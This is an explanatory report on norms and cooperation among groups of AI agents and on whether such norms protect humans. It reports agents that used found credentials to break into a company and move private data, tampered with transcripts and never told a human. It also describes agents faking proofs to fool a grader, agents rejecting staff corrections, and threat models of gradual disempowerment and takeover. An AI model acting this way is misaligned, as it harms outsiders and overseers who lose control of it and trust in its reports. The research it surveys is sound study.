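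To learn more about the scorer, the group needed members to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. Some long-running agents tried to recruit others that were poisoned or had little budget left. One volunteer announced a test and never reported back. Within ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat it. Another agent promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to delay by two hours. A peer urged it to keep its promise because the result could save hundreds of others. The agent decided that fairness required it to go ahead, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did.

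Not every agent accepted such risks. The agent that first proposed leaving behind a program to report on the scorer removed its own program shortly before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

The agents made these sacrifices in the false belief that they had no real chance of passing. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated, and often had a good chance of doing so.

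Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, and they describe persuasion and pressure but no penalties for refusing. This is hard to reconcile with theories that cooperation needs sanctions. One explanation is that the agents were mostly copies of one model that had learned to work in teams, and they usually lost little by sharing a discovery. They also expected to benefit. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, an automated analysis classed 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and only 21 as wanting to help their peers. Agents working for rival owners might share much less.

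### One veto, a few refusals and no alarm

The group's rules did once protect an outsider. An agent discovered that it could send email from a system the group had broken into, and considered politely asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It was unsure whether this was ethical, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it.

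The agent that asked recorded the objector's name as 38148C. 38148C appears to be the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and opened the way into the company's systems. It objected to deceiving a person but not to the much more harmful attack it was helping to carry out.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it. One agent that refused concluded that another agent was acting maliciously and that it should stay away. OpenAI quotes others that "walked away" and says some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But agents that had doubts usually carried on. One reasoned that the attack was outside its task, but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

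No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. The coders that noticed harm and left it to a colleague behaved similarly, but here even the agents that raised the alarm posted on the board instead of telling a human, so they told only the group they were reporting.

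### How much the investigators could check

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though the same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that it may have overstated how well coordinated the group was, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

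The researchers traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their collection, and estimate that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But their findings rest on different amounts of evidence. They searched every transcript for agents that considered alerting a human, but only 10 to 30 transcripts to establish that agents knew they were out of bounds. Their automated searches also missed some known cases of agents tampering with transcripts, so they could have missed an attempt to warn someone too. The stories about holds and mailboxes are selected examples, so they show that the norms sometimes worked, but not how often agents obeyed them.

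OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on the questions with the investigators, and removed some details before publication. The investigators say the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

### Objectors with nowhere to turn

Agents sometimes report their peers. Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to solve 71 mathematical problems. Their instructions forbade cheating. The agents had a public board, private messages, a library of successful proofs and a channel for complaints.

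After 57 minutes the group had solved 37 problems. One agent then found a way to trick the automatic grader, and its false proof went into the library, where others could copy it. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34. Sixty-two agents never noticed the trick. Of the 38 that knew about it, nine cheated readily, five gave in after seeing cheats take the credit, and 24 (63%) refused and protested. The protesters filed bug reports, proposed repairs and demanded that the organisers disqualify the cheats, and one went on strike.

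None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody was watching the complaints channel, and the agents had no power to remove a false proof or penalise its author. DeepMind's researchers concluded that such groups need graduated sanctions and a way to settle disputes.

Unlike the agents on the ExploitGym board, these agents had a reporting channel. That may explain why so many of them complained, but the models, instructions and tasks also differed. A fair test would give the same agents the same temptation with and without the channel.

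### A village that trusts its own records

The AI Village is a long-running public project by AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do. It began with four agents and now has 27, from several developers. The agents work eight hours a day on goals such as raising money for charity, and have their own computers, a group chat and memory files. AI Digest's staff set most of the goals, so people shape what the agents do much more than on the ExploitGym board.

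Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer and reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents tend to treat agreement as evidence. In one game, some agents were secret saboteurs and the group could vote to expel suspects. The group expelled GPT-5 after another agent claimed to see a coded message in badly indented code. It also expelled an agent that had a technical fault. When an administrator confirmed the next day that the fault was real, the agents let the vote stand, and one recorded that the expelled agent had lied about the fault.

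The agents resisted human correction on another occasion, after spending a day looking for a document that did not exist. When staff told them it didn't exist, they took this as an attempt to deceive them. One of the agents later wrote a history describing this as the moment when they chose to trust their collective experience. The agents usually accept correction, but these cases show that a group can treat its own record as a higher authority than the people in charge.

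The conformity experiments make such episodes less surprising. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4* quotes another case from AI Digest's own review. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, every other agent believed it was real, and the group wasted more than eight hours.

Agents in the Village have made some sensible rules too. While raising money for Doctors Without Borders, they adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians", meaning that donors should rely on official links and public receipts instead of an agent's good character. They then spent more effort on verification than on finding donors. They also write guides for newcomers but don't point newcomers to them. Conventions on the ExploitGym board probably spread better than these guides because agents saw the conventions in use whenever they read the board, whereas they would have to open a guide separately.

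Kozobarich calls the Village a field site, not a controlled experiment, so her examples cannot show how common these failures are. But the failures occurred in a group of different models, whereas almost every agent on the ExploitGym board was a copy of the same model.

### Moltbook and the people behind it

Moltbook, the social network for agents, is much larger. It opened in late January 2026, with topic-based communities and reputation scores. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records more than 2.8 million registered agents and 1.5 million posts, so over a million agents must never have posted. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received almost 97% of the upvotes.

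The strongest evidence of norms comes from *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them against agents from elsewhere. But they rarely held real conversations and often did not behave as their profiles described. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) questions whether their posting is social or only a superficial imitation of what people do online.

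It is also unclear which posts came from agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats every participant as an LLM agent with no human involved, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points out that anybody with the right access key could post in an agent's name. It also reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never appeared on the site.

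Even a post that an agent did write may reflect instructions it shares with thousands of other agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) separates the influence of these instructions from that of the underlying models by checking what changed when the platform revised its instructions. Strict limits changed agents' behaviour overnight, including how much they posted and how often they voted, but agents largely ignored gentler guidance. Their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same throughout, which suggests that these came from the underlying models. Some of the apparent agreement on norms may therefore come from shared instructions or shared training.

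This suggests that whoever writes the common instructions can govern such a population more easily than its members can. The ExploitGym agents also had strict instructions but broke them. The difference is probably that a limit on posting doesn't hinder an agent that has no goal on the site, whereas the ExploitGym agents believed that obeying would make them fail.

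## Would rules shared among AI agents protect humans?

The agents on the ExploitGym board made rules that worked, and the rules helped them break into another company. Rules that keep order among agents will protect people only if the agents have some reason to take people's interests into account, such as wanting some of the same things, needing people's work, or fearing what people could do to them. The rules must also constrain the strongest agent. People need a way to choose the rules, and someone to hold responsible when a group of agents breaks them.

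### Three biased advisers

Several agents can sometimes serve a person well even though none is aligned and they share no rules. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove this for a user who takes advice from AI models built by companies with their own aims. One of their examples is a doctor whose AI advisers each favour a different company's drugs.

Suppose a doctor has three advisers. All of them want patients to recover, but each has two biases. One is towards branded drugs (positive) or generic ones (negative), and the other is towards surgery (positive) or medication (negative). The doctor has neither bias.

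| | Bias towards branded drugs | Bias towards surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 3 | 0 |
| Adviser B | −1 | 2 |
| Adviser C | −2 | −2 |
| Average of the three | 0 | 0 |

On a graph with one bias on each axis, the three advisers are the corners of a triangle, and the doctor is inside it at (0, 0). The triangle is the advisers' convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of their positions.

In general, let *u* measure how good an action is for the user in a given situation, and let *U*ᵢ measure how good it is for adviser *i*. The condition is that some weighted average of the *U*ᵢ, plus a constant, stays within ε of *u* for every action and situation. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The user then does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser. If an aligned adviser would give the user 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.05, the user gets at least 0.8.

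The proof is short when the user tests all the advisers and then picks the best one:

1. Suppose the user ends up more than 2ε worse off than with aligned advice.
2. Any company could then win the user by offering aligned advice, and the outcome would be the same whichever company did it.
3. In equilibrium, no company gains by changing its adviser alone. Every company must therefore like the present outcome at least as much as the aligned one.
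4. The weighted average of the companies' preferences must then favour the present outcome too, or be indifferent.
5. But that average matches the user's own preferences to within ε for each outcome, so the user cannot be more than 2ε worse off. This contradicts the first step.

Competition is essential here. In an example from Collina and colleagues, a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and the judge's interests are exactly the sum of the lawyers' interests. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer ignores the other when planning, the judge acquits half of the guilty. If the lawyers take each other into account, the judge decides every case correctly in equilibrium.

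The researchers also tested whether real models meet the condition. They had a model rate films under 100 differently worded prompts and compared the ratings with people's. The best weighted average of the model's ratings had 71% less error than the ratings from the best single prompt, but a simple average had more. An experiment on moral judgements found a 52% reduction, but the same model played both the user and the advisers, so any bias in the model would affect both.

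### Shared bias and side payments

Now suppose all three medical advisers lean 3 points further towards surgery. Every weighted average then favours surgery by at least 1 point, so the doctor is outside the triangle. Competition no longer guarantees unbiased advice about surgery, because no company gains by correcting a bias that all three advisers share.

Collina and colleagues show that if developers try to match the user's interests and their errors are independent, a large enough group of advisers will almost certainly meet the condition. With ten possible actions, ten situations, an ε of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives 415 advisers. Fewer may be enough in practice, but even thousands would not remove an error that all of them learned from the same data.

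Companies that can pay one another can collude at the user's expense, even if the condition holds exactly. Without payments, an agreement that benefits every company with a positive weight must also benefit the user, because the user's interests are a weighted average of theirs. Suppose the weights are one-quarter for company A and three-quarters for company B. Slanted advice benefits A by 2.5 and harms B by 1.5, so the user loses 0.5. B would normally refuse, but if A pays B 2 to accept it, each company ends up 0.5 better off and the user still loses 0.5. An enforceable contract would secure this deal, as it would for the two Cournot firms. An agreement among only some of the companies can also harm the user.

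The theorem also assumes that companies fix their advisers' behaviour in advance and that users can judge the advice accurately. It covers a single user, or many users who want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the approach to users with different aims. In one version of its condition, each company's aims are a mix of users' aims, and every user's aims are included by at least one company. The result does not protect people whose aims no company includes.

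### When institutions stop needing people

Competition protects the doctor because the companies care what the doctor decides. If AI systems made the decisions themselves, they would no longer have to persuade anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that whole societies could lose this kind of protection little by little, even if no AI tried to seize power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot work without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and household spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and businesses would have less reason to make what people need. As in Critch's story, companies that kept humans in charge would fall behind.

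Governments also depend on people, who pay taxes and staff the army and the police. States that live on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens, and states that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay an unjust order. *Extreme power concentration* points out that AI agents could be far more loyal than these people. If agents that always obeyed the shared rules replaced them, whoever wrote the rules would no longer face this check.

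Culture has had a similar limit, since an idea that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them. If AI systems can produce and spread ideas by themselves, harmful ideas could last longer.

Kulveit and colleagues do not expect these institutions to keep one another in check. If people lost their wages and the state supported them with taxes on AI, they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion. All this could happen even if each AI system followed its instructions correctly, so shared rules would not prevent it unless they protected people's influence directly. The researchers suggest measuring that influence, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and giving people AI delegates, but say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan.

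### Would people really lose control?

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, replies that the convincing versions of this story either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. People who own capital would still have an income without wages, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. The main states and AI companies have perhaps a few dozen leaders. Truthful AI advisers would warn these leaders that they were about to lose control, and a group that small could probably agree to stop. Davidson guesses that aligned AI leaving everyone powerless is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

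*How to Count AIs* (2026) likewise points out that people would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption.

Defenders of the argument answer that property and taxes are only as secure as the state that enforces them. People who lose their savings can't fall back on wages if they have none. Formal power can also become empty, as it has for the British king, in whose name the government still collects taxes. But British kings lost their power largely through rebellion and the threat of it, so the example is weak evidence that power can be lost quietly.

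People also disagree about whether good advice would be enough. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of the argument says that even fully aligned personal representatives might fail to solve collective problems. States in an arms race might all have brilliant AI diplomats and still not reach an agreement, because cleverer diplomats may also be better at making threats. The co-author is unsure whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

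Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that everybody would lose control, but it gives most people little reassurance, because if a few owners kept all the power, the joint outcome could still be unacceptable to nearly everyone it affected.

### How much leverage people would need

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, puts the argument about dependence into a simple model. People and AI systems divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI systems do not care about people. Let *x* be the share that people need to live as well as they did before AI. Let *d* be the fraction of their potential output that the AI systems would lose without people's contribution, and *c* the fraction that people could cost them in a conflict. The AI systems will accept a deal that leaves people better off than before only if

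*x* < *d* + *c*.

Suppose people need 10% of the resources. If the AI systems would lose 20% of their output without people, such a deal is possible. If they would lose only 5%, people must also be able to reduce their output by more than another 5%. Once the AI systems don't need people at all, people must be able to reduce it by more than 10%. This becomes harder as AI systems grow more productive, because the same damage is a smaller fraction of their output.

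Even if a deal is possible, it is not guaranteed. AI systems with a strong bargaining position could offer people just enough to keep them working. Competition among AI systems for people's work would raise the offer, but never above *d*.

Hanson argues for living under a shared law with agents whose values differ from ours. Mohseni argues that once people have lost their leverage, such a law can bind AI systems only if it is enforced by another AI or by a constraint inside each system. On this argument, alignment still matters, because an AI enforcer would need to care about people and a constraint inside each system is a form of alignment.

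The model's pessimistic conclusion rests partly on the assumption that AI systems can always use more resources, so anything left to people is a loss to those systems. An AI with modest goals might reach them without taking anything from people, and Mohseni accepts that people would then be no worse off than before.

### A cap on the strongest agent

Under one proposal, a society of agents would agree in advance to limit how much power any member may hold. This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people would choose fair rules if they did not know what place they would have in society. Each agent would have a reason to accept the limit, because it could end up with the most power but is more likely to end up among the rest.

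Suppose ten agents share 100 units of computing power. Without a cap on each agent's share, one of them eventually gets 51 units and leaves the others 1 each. The remaining 40 are lost, because the leader has driven out agents whose work kept the system running. With a cap of 19, the leader gets 19 and the others get 9 each. If every agent is equally likely to lead, each expects 6 units without the cap and 10 with it, so all ten vote for it.

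The vote for the cap depends on agents not knowing which of them will lead. If an agent's chance of leading is *p*, it expects 1 + 50*p* without the cap and 9 + 10*p* with it, so it will oppose the cap if it thinks its chance of leading is above one in five. The developers and agents that are already ahead have the least reason to agree.

Once a leader emerges, it would gain 32 units by breaking the agreement. It may foresee the damage to the system, but most of that falls on others, so it will keep the agreement only if it expects a sanction greater than 32. The cap helps the other nine agents impose one, since they hold 81 units between them while the leader holds 19. But they would face a second-order dilemma, because each would rather leave the burden of punishing to the others.

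A leader could also get around the cap. If the rule limits computing power, an advantage in data, software or influence over whoever writes the rules may matter more. The leader could also hide what it holds, perhaps by dividing it among agents that appear independent. A very low cap would make cheating less dangerous but also prevent useful work that needs a lot of computing power in one place.

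Even a perfect cap of this kind protects the agents only from one another. Each agent could stay within its limit while together they took nearly everything. To protect themselves, people would need a separate limit on the agents' total share, and the agents have no selfish reason to accept one, because none of them could find itself in people's position. Mohseni advises building such commitments while people can still halt the development of more independent AI, since any later deal would reflect the AI systems' greater bargaining power. Control over chips and data centres could provide the leverage to halt development, but only to the people who have that control.

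### Who chooses the rules?

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tested a way for the public to write rules for an AI model. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online tool that groups people who vote alike. The organisers turned the principles that had support across the groups into a constitution and trained a model on it. The model showed less social bias in tests than one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic, and was about as good at language and mathematics.

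The experiment showed that ordinary people can write rules that developers can use. But it produced rules for one company's model, and a population of agents has many developers in many countries. Looking for broad agreement also leaves out the questions that divide people most, such as who should bear an unavoidable loss. And principles for a single assistant may not cover harms that appear only when many agents interact. The public might do better to choose limits on joint outcomes, such as how much total power AI systems may hold, and leave experts to design rules that keep the agents within those limits.

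### Who answers for a group?

When a group of agents does harm, there may be no individual to blame. The philosopher Christian List discusses this problem with Franklin and Rachman (2026) in *Q&A*. He argues that some groups are agents in their own right. A group agent must represent its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd crossing a square does not.

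On the ExploitGym board, the small team that agreed on who could change its shared file seems close to meeting the criteria. The whole board is harder to classify because its 1,200 agents had overlapping aims but no settled way to make decisions together.

List uses the term "responsibility gap" for harm that nobody can answer for. The law closes some of these gaps by holding a company liable even when none of its employees is at fault. List suggested in 2021 that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can act as moral agents or an arrangement exists to transfer liability for them. *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of legal entity for AI agents, the "A-corp", which can hold assets. A court could take those assets, which partly answers List's question of how to punish a group of AI agents.

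How courts divide liability matters as much as whether they impose it. In the earlier case where the ten assistants' requests harm only outsiders, each assistant that acts gains 1 for its user and does 2 of harm. If a court makes each user pay for the harm their own assistant did, acting leaves the user 1 worse off, so the assistants hold back. But if nobody can tell which assistant sent which requests, the court might divide the bill equally among the users. Each act then costs the assistant's own user only 0.2, so acting again leaves that user 0.8 better off.

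If one company owned all ten assistants and had to pay for all the harm, it would gain 10, owe 20, and have good reason to stop them. It would not need to know which assistant had done what. But ten separate owners have no reason to form such a company, because it would make them pay for harm they can now leave to others. The law would have to require such a company, or records that trace each request to its sender.
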